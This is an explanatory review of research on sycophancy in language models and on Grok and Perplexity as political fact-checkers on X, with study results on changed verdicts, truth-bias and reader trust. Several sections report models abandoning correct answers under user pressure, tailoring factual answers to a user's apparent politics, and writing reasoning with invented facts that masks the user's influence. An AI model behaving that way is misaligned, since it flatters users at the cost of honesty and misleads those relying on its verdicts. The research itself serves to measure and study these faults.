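If raters choose the agreeable reply over the correct one 55 per cent of the time, the usual formula for training a reward model gives the agreeable reply a score that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. A model trained only to maximise the score would then give the agreeable reply every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, so the real effect is weaker, but a slight preference among raters can still become a much more regular tendency in the model.

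Two early studies shaped how researchers test whether models yield to users. Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography of a user, including an opinion, and counted how often the models chose the answer that matched that opinion. Sharma and colleagues (2023) also challenged a model after it had answered. According to Barkett and colleagues, Sharma's team found that models of human preferences sometimes rate sycophantic replies above truthful ones.

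The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it agreed with users too readily. According to Jittham, users had reported that it endorsed obviously incorrect claims. Newer models are still sycophantic. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36 per cent of a set of self-contradictory maths problems, and on 70 per cent when the researchers excluded problems beyond its ability. They also found that training on human feedback made the behaviour worse.

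### Counting changed verdicts

In the simplest test, researchers ask the model for a verdict, add the user's belief, and ask again. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), a typical prompt is a yes/no question followed by "I think the answer is No. What do you think?" The model may reply only "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Other prompts state the opposite belief, whether or not it is correct.

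Testing a model both when the user believes the answer is yes and when the user believes it is no helps to separate sycophancy from a general tendency to say yes. If the model answers "yes" to 80 per cent of questions in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, the 20-point difference is the effect of the user's belief. A general tendency to say yes would raise both figures and leave the difference much the same.

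This difference doesn't show whether the model was wrong to change its answer, since a user's belief may be reasonable evidence when the model knows little about the subject.

### How far should a model move?

Bayes' rule gives the correct change in a probability when new evidence arrives. For a claim X and a piece of evidence E, the new probability is

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

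Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent probability that the richest 1 per cent pay 40 per cent of income tax, and a user then says they believe it. If 60 per cent of users would say this when the claim is true and 40 per cent when it is false, the new probability should be

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69 per cent

A model that moves to 80 per cent has gone 11 points too far. If the user merely repeats the belief, the probability should stay at 69 per cent, because repetition adds no evidence.

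In practice, nobody knows how reliable a given user is. In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues avoid guessing by using the model's response to someone else's opinion as the comparison. They measure the extra movement for the user in log odds:

extra shift = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

where p₁ is the model's probability after a third party's opinion and p₂ is its probability after the user's. If these are 70 and 80 per cent, the extra shift is 0.54. The table shows the average results when the models stated a probability directly.

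| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Extra shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

An extra shift of 1.16 would take a probability from 50 to 76 per cent, while one of 0.07 would take it only to 52. For GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the total movement also occurred when the opinion came from someone other than the user. Without this third-party comparison, all of the movement would have been counted as sycophancy.

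Atwell and colleagues also test whether sycophancy moves a model's probability further from the one Bayes' rule implies, given the model's own estimates. They report that it increases the error when the model has already moved too far, and often reduces the error when the model has moved too little. The increase is unavoidable, because they select cases in which the model's probability was already too high and the user's opinion pushed it higher. The reduction is more interesting, because a model that has moved too little can look more rational when it yields to the user.

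The researchers then trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent estimates. Its shift toward a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, while the extra shift when the opinion was the user's fell from 1.16 to 0.12. The model mostly learned to treat other people's opinions like the user's, and its total shift toward the user's opinion fell by only a third. A developer who looked only at the extra shift would overestimate how well the training worked.

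BASIL's tasks were predicting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging what is acceptable in different countries. The method could be applied to political claims, but these results don't show how far a model would yield to the user on them.

### Truth-bias in reasoning models

A model that reasons before it answers might be harder to fool when fact-checking. Barkett and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Isn't Enough* with 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented. Eight models judged every review under three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgements. One prompt asked only whether the writer was lying, another warned that the text might be deceptive, and the last said that half the reviews were deceptive.

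Six of the models form three pairs, each made up of a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same company. The table shows how often each model called a review truthful, with 50 per cent as the ideal. The accuracy figures are averages over the three prompts.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Warning | Told that half are deceptive | Average truth-bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.5% | 69.5% |
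| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 44.8% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% | 66.8% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 55.3% | 52.3% |

The reasoning models had an average truth-bias of 59.3 per cent, and the others 71.0 per cent. But DeepSeek's reasoning model was much more credulous than its ordinary one, and with only three pairs of models, the 12-point difference is weak evidence about reasoning in general. The prompt could matter more, as a warning about deception lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's truth-bias by 37.5 points and left it too suspicious. A low truth-bias doesn't guarantee good judgement. DeepSeek V3 was close to the ideal 50 per cent but barely more accurate than chance.

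Barkett and colleagues see signs of sycophancy in GPT-4.1, R1 and o4-mini, along with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, because these models recognised genuine reviews much better than fake ones. GPT-4.1 was right about 98 per cent of the genuine reviews and 16 per cent of the fakes. However, when half the reviews are genuine,

accuracy on genuine reviews − accuracy on fakes = 2 × truth-bias − 100

in percentage points. For GPT-4.1, both sides equal about 82. The supposed sign of sycophancy is therefore the truth-bias again in another form.

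### Reasoning that hides the user's influence

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested reasoning when the prompt included a user's belief, which Barkett and colleagues had not done. They gave six models about 3,000 questions with known answers, on subjects such as mathematics and common misconceptions. The prompt then suggested a wrong answer, either as the user's guess or as the view of "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often a model that had been right switched to the suggested answer.

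| Model | User's guess, direct answer | User's guess, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

Writing out their reasoning made five of the six models less likely to yield to the user, some of them much less likely. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became more sycophantic, so reasoning doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Models also yielded more often when their original answer was wrong, which suggests that they are easier to sway when they know less.

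Feng and colleagues count deference to the professor as sycophancy too. On the Bayesian view, some of this deference may be reasonable, because a professor is more likely than an anonymous user to be right about a mathematics problem. But a model that had the correct answer and could check it had little reason to defer.

When reasoning ended in the user's wrong answer, it often contained invented facts, calculation errors or steps that contradicted each other. Its length, vocabulary, grammar and tone were much like those of unbiased reasoning, so a reader who checks whether an explanation sounds careful would probably miss the user's influence. Reworking the steps gives a better chance of finding it.

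The researchers also examined the internals of the three open models and found that the preference for the user's answer could grow stronger or weaker as the model wrote. This fits the finding that reasoning sometimes leads a model to the correct answer and sometimes away from it.

### Repeated objections

Real users can argue with a verdict they dislike. Jittham tested how models respond, using 200 balanced hotel reviews and the six paired models that Barkett and colleagues had used. After a model judged a review, the user either asked "Are you sure?" or said that the model was wrong and asserted the opposite. In another version, the model listed reasons for and against its verdict before deciding again.

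The models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their verdicts when only asked to reconsider, and 15.5 to 34 per cent when contradicted. Jittham concludes that AI agents, which may go through many rounds of feedback on one task, will become more sycophantic with more rounds. The experiment had at most three turns and no tools, so it tests only one part of how such agents work.

Some of the figures also conflict. On average, models changed 19.4 per cent of verdicts from right to wrong when contradicted, and 6.1 per cent from wrong to right. That should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall is only 6.3. GPT-4.1 initially called 92.5 per cent of reviews truthful, so most of the objections would have pushed it the other way. Oddly, that share rose to 96.5 per cent after it was contradicted. It is plausible that models change verdicts under pressure, but these figures are a poor guide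 to how much accuracy they lose.

Huang and Zhang ran a much larger test, with about 760,000 replayed conversations and eleven recent models. They separated users who assert the opposite answer from users who only challenge the model's answer, and subtracted the changes that occurred without any objection. On questions about whether an action was wrong, a fairly confident opposing opinion changed GPT-5 mini's answer in an extra 38.1 per cent of cases, compared with 4.7 per cent for a mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer less often after the opposing opinion (13.1 per cent) than after the mild challenge (21.7 per cent). The two kinds of susceptibility were almost uncorrelated across models.

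A ranking based on one objection may therefore not hold for another. The effects were also about 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers already varied than on questions it always answered the same way. If the same is true of factual claims, a test of easy claims will underestimate how often a model yields to the user on disputed ones.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a changed answer is either a correction or a mistake. After an objection, one model recalculated and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any working. A single flip rate does not distinguish between these behaviours. The answer format also matters, because objections pushed models towards "no" in a yes/no test. In fact-checking, that could look like healthy scepticism about a claim.

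### Training for warmth

Developers also train chatbots to sound friendly, which could make them less likely to correct people. Li and colleagues note that validation can increase a user's confidence in flawed reasoning. They don't count warmth itself as sycophancy, since a response can be sympathetic and still correct the user.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that empathy isn't to blame for these declines. Its sycophancy test uses 900 questions from Perez and colleagues, divided equally between philosophy, language research and American politics. The political questions are nearly balanced, with 141 conservative and 159 liberal user profiles, but they ask for opinions, so a model that picks the user's answer isn't necessarily yielding on a fact. This part of the evidence therefore can't settle whether warmth makes a model yield on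 factual claims.

### Does the user's politics change the verdict?

Few experiments have directly tested whether models change their fact-checking verdicts to suit the user's politics. Models change their political opinions for conservative and liberal users, but their verdicts don't necessarily change as much. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, all six models yielded to the user more often on questions without a correct answer than on questions with one.

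The closest test is *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), in which a DeepSeek model played users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in three tones. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok but did not state their ideology. The researchers repeated each combination of outlook and tone 100 times.

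*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. The effects were strongest for users with extreme views. The difference in confidence is direct evidence that a user's apparent politics can affect how a chatbot presents a fact.

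The chatbots may have been responding partly to arguments and not to ideology alone, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to argue, support their claims with facts and try to persuade the chatbot. A good fact-checker should consider such arguments. The 60 to 90 per cent figure also describes agreement in a conversation, not the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

Yielding equally to both sides wouldn't necessarily do equal harm, either. The liberal persona believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, and the populist one that the system is open to manipulation and lacks transparency. A chatbot that yielded to both would usually give the liberal answers closer to the evidence. On other topics the populist might get the more accurate answers, so a fair test needs false beliefs that are popular on each side.

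In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a yes/no question about a politically charged fact to the end of 8,011 real chats by 1,396 people, then compared the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The models' answers fit a conservative worldview more closely when the earlier chat came from an older person, and a liberal one when it came from a younger person.

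This suggests that a model's factual answers can change even if the user says nothing about politics in the question. But age is only a rough guide to party affiliation, and older and younger people may have discussed different subjects in the earlier chats. The researchers also measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. With thousands of chats, very small differences can be statistically significant. The average effects the researchers plot for gender and ethnicity are around 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a 50 per cent chance of "yes" by two or three points.

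By contrast, He and colleagues found that their left-wing and right-wing fact-checking bots each gave highly consistent verdicts on a given headline from one user to the next, even though the users had a range of political views. The verdicts were about as accurate as those the bots had given to a standard prompt before the study. The bots could look up published fact-checks, which may have made them harder to sway, and many participants may never have revealed their politics to the bots.

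None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot makes different errors on a balanced list of true and false claims when told that its user is a Democrat than when told that its user is a Republican. A user's apparent politics can probably affect factual answers in some conversations, but it is not known how often this reverses a verdict or whether it does so equally for both sides.

### When a left lean meets a sycophantic habit

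The two faults could strengthen each other for some users and offset each other for others. Suppose a model with neither fault would accept 20 per cent of false claims. A left lean raises that rate by 5 percentage points for claims that favour the left and lowers it by 5 for claims that favour the right. Sycophancy raises it by 10 points when a claim suits the user's side and lowers it by 10 when it doesn't.

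| User | False claims favouring the left that the model accepts | False claims favouring the right that the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Politics unknown | 25% | 15% |
| Left-wing | 35% | 5% |
| Right-wing | 15% | 25% |

The effects add up to a 30-point gap between the two kinds of falsehood for the left-wing user, but they partly cancel for the right-wing user, leaving a 10-point gap in the right's favour. If the sycophancy effect were only 5 points, the right-wing user would get equal error rates, and the model would look fair to that user because its two faults cancelled out.

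Averaging over the two users gives 25 and 15 per cent, the same figures as for an unknown user, so the sycophancy cannot be seen in the average. If the lean were removed but not the sycophancy, the model would still too often tell each user that their own side's false claims are true.

Real effects may not simply add together. In Fu and colleagues' tests of political commentary, two cues about the user had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that a political signal may work differently when it agrees with a model's existing stance. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right that models assume a left-leaning user when the prompt doesn't describe one, part of the apparent lean measured without a user description would be sycophancy.

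## Chatbots as fact-checkers on social media

On X, formerly Twitter, anyone who doubts a post can reply to it, tag @grok or @AskPerplexity, and ask "is this true?" Grok comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, and @AskPerplexity from the AI search company Perplexity. The chatbots answer publicly, and their replies provide a record of how they judge political claims outside the laboratory.

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the bot's first twelve weeks on X, in spring 2025. About 80 per cent of the requests were replies in existing threads, and 17.8 per cent asked Grok to verify something. Three quarters of the users made only one request. Grok's typical reply had 44 views, so most verdicts probably reached few people besides the asker.

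Grok is much faster than X's other fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and rate each other's. X displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts that users asked about had a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

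### What the bots draw on

The bots use material from the web and social media. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, noticed that many of the bots' replies cited fact-checkers, including BOOM itself. Alt News' *You know nothing, Grok* points out that Grok also uses posts on X, which may be false.

Readers often can't tell which kind of source a verdict depends on. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify about 30,000 of Grok's answers. Roughly 30 per cent named a source or gave a link, 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10 per cent offered no evidence.

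Chatbots are least reliable on breaking news, before anyone has published a fact-check. The misinformation researcher Cameron Martel explains in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) that language models have no stored information about current events. The article cites an Al Jazeera report that Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (DFRLab, 2025) describes similar problems during that conflict.

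### Who asks, and about whose posts

In the largest study, *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity that they could identify on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots, and most were about politics, economics or current events. A September 2026 revision of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, gives a count of 1,555,275.

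The 7.6 per cent is less than half the share that Bobek and colleagues found. Their sample covered all languages but only Grok's first weeks, and they used a language model to classify each request by purpose. Either difference could explain the gap.

In a summary on Bluesky, Rand reported that Republicans were 59 per cent more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16 per cent more likely to use Perplexity. But users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts, and Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to be the target of a request.

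Both bots also rated a higher share of the questioned posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. This difference is separate from how often users question each party's posts, and the two effects compound. Suppose users question 200 Republican and 100 Democratic posts, and a bot rates 50 per cent of the Republican posts and 40 per cent of the Democratic posts inaccurate. It then publishes 100 negative verdicts on Republicans and 40 on Democrats, although the rates differ by only 10 points.

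As with PolitiFact's ratings, unequal rates needn't mean bias, and here users choose which posts get checked.

### How often the bots agree

When users asked both Grok and Perplexity about the same post, the bots gave the same rating 52.6 per cent of the time. In 13.6 per cent of cases, one rated the post true and the other false. In the remaining third, the ratings differed less sharply.

That agreement is poor but better than chance. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok rated 40 per cent of posts true, 38 per cent false and 20 per cent mixed, and declined to rate the rest. Two bots giving random verdicts in those proportions would agree on about 34 per cent of posts and contradict each other on about 30 per cent. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different categories.

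Wack and Warren found much closer agreement when they gave Perplexity's search model a sample of posts that Grok had judged. Leaving out claims it couldn't resolve, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. These figures exclude posts that Grok rated as mixed. If one similarly leaves out the partial disagreements in the data from Renault and colleagues, agreement rises to

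52.6 / (52.6 + 13.6) = 79 per cent

so the two studies are closer than they look. The bots seldom contradict each other outright, but they often differ over whether a claim deserves a clear verdict.

Renault and colleagues also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok on X with fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on X with fact-checkers | 57.7% |
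| Grok 4, accessed directly, with fact-checkers | 64% |
| Fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

The bots on X agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Grok 4 did better when the researchers used it through xAI's developer interface, so a reply on X isn't necessarily the best verdict the company's models can give.

A bot could agree with fact-checkers more often than the 64 per cent of the time that they agree with each other. Suppose there are only two possible ratings and the fact-checkers make mistakes independently. Two fact-checkers who are each right 76 per cent of the time will then agree about 64 per cent of the time (0.76² + 0.24²), while a bot that is always right will agree with each of them 76 per cent of the time. A bot that matches the 64 per cent is therefore about as good as one more fact-checker, and could still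 improve.

The gap between Grok and the human fact-checkers is also uncertain. In the September 2026 revision, which uses 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. The gap shrank partly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less often on the larger set.

A sample of 100 posts is too small to show whether the bots make mistakes equally often on the two parties' posts. If half the posts came from each party and half of each party's posts were true, each party would have only 25 true posts. Wrongly flagging one more of them would raise the error rate on that party's true posts by 4 percentage points.

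### Why two bots might point the same way

The harsher verdicts on Republicans don't seem to come from the companies' politics, since one would then expect Grok and Perplexity to differ. Musk wants a model closer to his own views, although Grok still leaned left in the Washington Post's test. Grok also doesn't seem to be siding with its users, who are more often Republican, but the evidence for this is weaker. Republicans also question Republicans' posts, and someone who asks "is this true?" may be hoping for either answer.

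Community Notes offers some independent support. In an earlier study, the same three researchers found that its contributors flagged Republicans' posts as misleading about twice as often as Democrats', according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*. Their data ended in June 2024, before Grok began answering questions in threads, so the bot's replies can't have influenced the contributors. The rule for displaying notes also makes it hard for one political side alone to get a note published.

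At least part of the gap therefore probably reflects real differences between the posts. But the two bots could still share a bias, because both are trained on large amounts of web text and consult the web when they answer. If left-leaning outlets dominate the sources they find, or if fact-checkers treat one party more harshly, both bots can make the same mistakes.

Suppose 40 per cent of each party's questioned posts are false, and both bots catch 90 per cent of them. Because of their common sources, both also wrongly flag 25 per cent of true Republican posts but only 10 per cent of true Democratic ones. Each bot then rates

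Republican posts: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 51 per cent inaccurate

Democratic posts: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 42 per cent inaccurate

The bots would rate Republicans' posts as false more often, even though the parties are equally accurate in this example. The same gap in a second bot's ratings is strong evidence of a real difference between the parties only if the two bots' errors have different causes.

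The bots could also be right about the direction of a partisan difference but exaggerate its size. Blind labelling by people from both parties, or swapping the name on a post, would help test this, as it would for politicians' claims.

A shared bias would matter more if the bots displaced Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared activity after Grok's launch with a projection of the earlier trend. The numbers of contributors, requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell in the first three months. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop in proposed notes, but say their data can't show that Grok caused it. The bots sometimes disagree with the volunteers, and according to Glauser they rated as true between 21 and 28 per cent of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading.

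### Do readers believe the verdicts?

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment, also led by DeVerna, in which Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, some participants saw ChatGPT's verdicts, some could choose whether to see them, some saw human fact-checks and some saw no fact-checks. ChatGPT's verdicts didn't improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false ones more when its verdict was uncertain.

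The model's weak performance probably explains much of this. According to He and colleagues, it labelled only 15 per cent of the true headlines as true, so even readers who trusted every verdict would have had little help recognising accurate news.

Later experiments used better verdicts and found clearer benefits. In a preregistered experiment, Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies.

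He and colleagues also used their left-wing and right-wing bots to measure what happens when a chatbot is wrong. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a bot about them, and rated them again. The 412 people in the first study used both bots, while the 293 in the second chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headlines | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | "Unverifiable" |
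|---|---|---|---|
| True, study 1 | +0.93 | −0.96 | −0.63 |
| True, study 2 | +1.09 | −1.02 | +0.19 |
| False, study 1 | −0.78 | +0.45 | −0.49 |
| False, study 2 | −0.85 | +0.27 | −0.66 |

Nobody rated the headlines a second time without a bot, so part of the change may come from people reconsidering their first ratings. But trust moved in opposite directions after right and wrong verdicts, which suggests that people were following the bots' verdicts.

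With true headlines, a wrong verdict did about as much damage as a correct one did good. Using the first study's figures, and leaving aside "unverifiable" answers, a bot that labelled half of the true headlines correctly would leave average trust in them almost unchanged. At 90 per cent accuracy, it would raise trust by

0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.74 points

These numbers also show how carry-over could affect readers. If a bot wrongly flagged 10 per cent of true headlines that help the left and 20 per cent of those that help the right, trust in the first group of headlines would rise by 0.74 points and trust in the second by 0.55. Readers would become better informed about both, but they would gain less on facts that favour the right.

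### When the bot seems to be on the other side

People tend to choose a fact-checker that shares their politics. In the second study by He and colleagues, 89 per cent of liberals and 75 per cent of moderates chose the left-wing bot, and 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right-wing one. The researchers had listed some of the news outlets each bot would use, without describing either bot as liberal or conservative.

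Once people were using a bot, its politics made little difference. The exception in the first study was true headlines that were politically distant from the reader. He and colleagues measured a reader's distance from the bot and from the headline on seven-point scales. In their regression, each extra point of distance from the bot changes the gain in trust by

0.099 − 0.051 × (distance from the headline)

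For a headline 4 points away from the reader, this is −0.105, so a bot that is also 4 points away would raise trust by 0.42 points less than one that shares the reader's politics. A conservative may therefore be harder to convince when a left-wing bot confirms a fact that helps Democrats. The formula simplifies the result, since the clear difference was between distant bots and moderately distant ones. The pattern didn't appear for false headlines or in the second study, where few people had chosen a bot they disagreed with.

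Renault and colleagues found a clearer split with real products. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. Rand also reported that trust in Grok was highly polarised. The bots that He and colleagues built had visible leanings but no public reputation, whereas people may already have opinions about Grok and its owner. Two bots could therefore publish the same correct verdict and persuade different people.

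### Do AI fact-checks work mainly on progressives?

University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false posts about subjects such as vaccines and taxes. Some posts carried a fact-check from an AI system or a human, and the source had either a good or a poor reputation. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to AI and human fact-checks and relied more on the source's reputation.

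The title goes further than this result, which is that the AI system's advantage over human fact-checkers was mostly limited to progressives. Conservatives could have responded equally to the two kinds of fact-check because both worked or because neither did.

A larger experiment found that AI labels had an advantage among Republicans too. For *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans in September 2025 and showed them invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump. Each participant saw twelve misleading posts and five true ones in an imitation of Facebook, and could like, share or comment on them. Without a label, participants engaged with 57.5 per cent of the misleading posts. The table shows how labels changed this rate.

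| Source named on the label | Change in engagement with misleading posts |
|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | −1.0 points (not significant) |
| Other users | −2.1 points |
| AI | −2.3 points |

These averages leave out the 241 people who never engaged with any post, but including them doesn't change the pattern. AI labels reduced engagement significantly more than fact-checkers' labels did, though only by 1.3 points.

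The two results are partly compatible because the experiments measured different things. Shan and colleagues asked people how believable a post was, while Hegemann recorded what people did with a post, and people sometimes share posts they doubt. Hegemann also had no Democrats for comparison, so AI labels might have worked even better on them. Every misleading post supported Trump, so labels from fact-checkers may have been especially unconvincing, since many Republicans think fact-checkers favour one side.

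The dates of the studies may also matter. Shan and colleagues used news from 2020 and 2022, largely before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar. Hegemann cites a 2020 experiment in which AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false news, and suggests attitudes have changed since. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when they knew AI had been involved.

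A label also gives readers less to judge than a chatbot does. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues could read an explanation, open its sources and ask further questions, which may be why the bot's politics mattered so little. Because of this difference, experiments with labels are a poor guide to how someone will react to a full reply from Grok.
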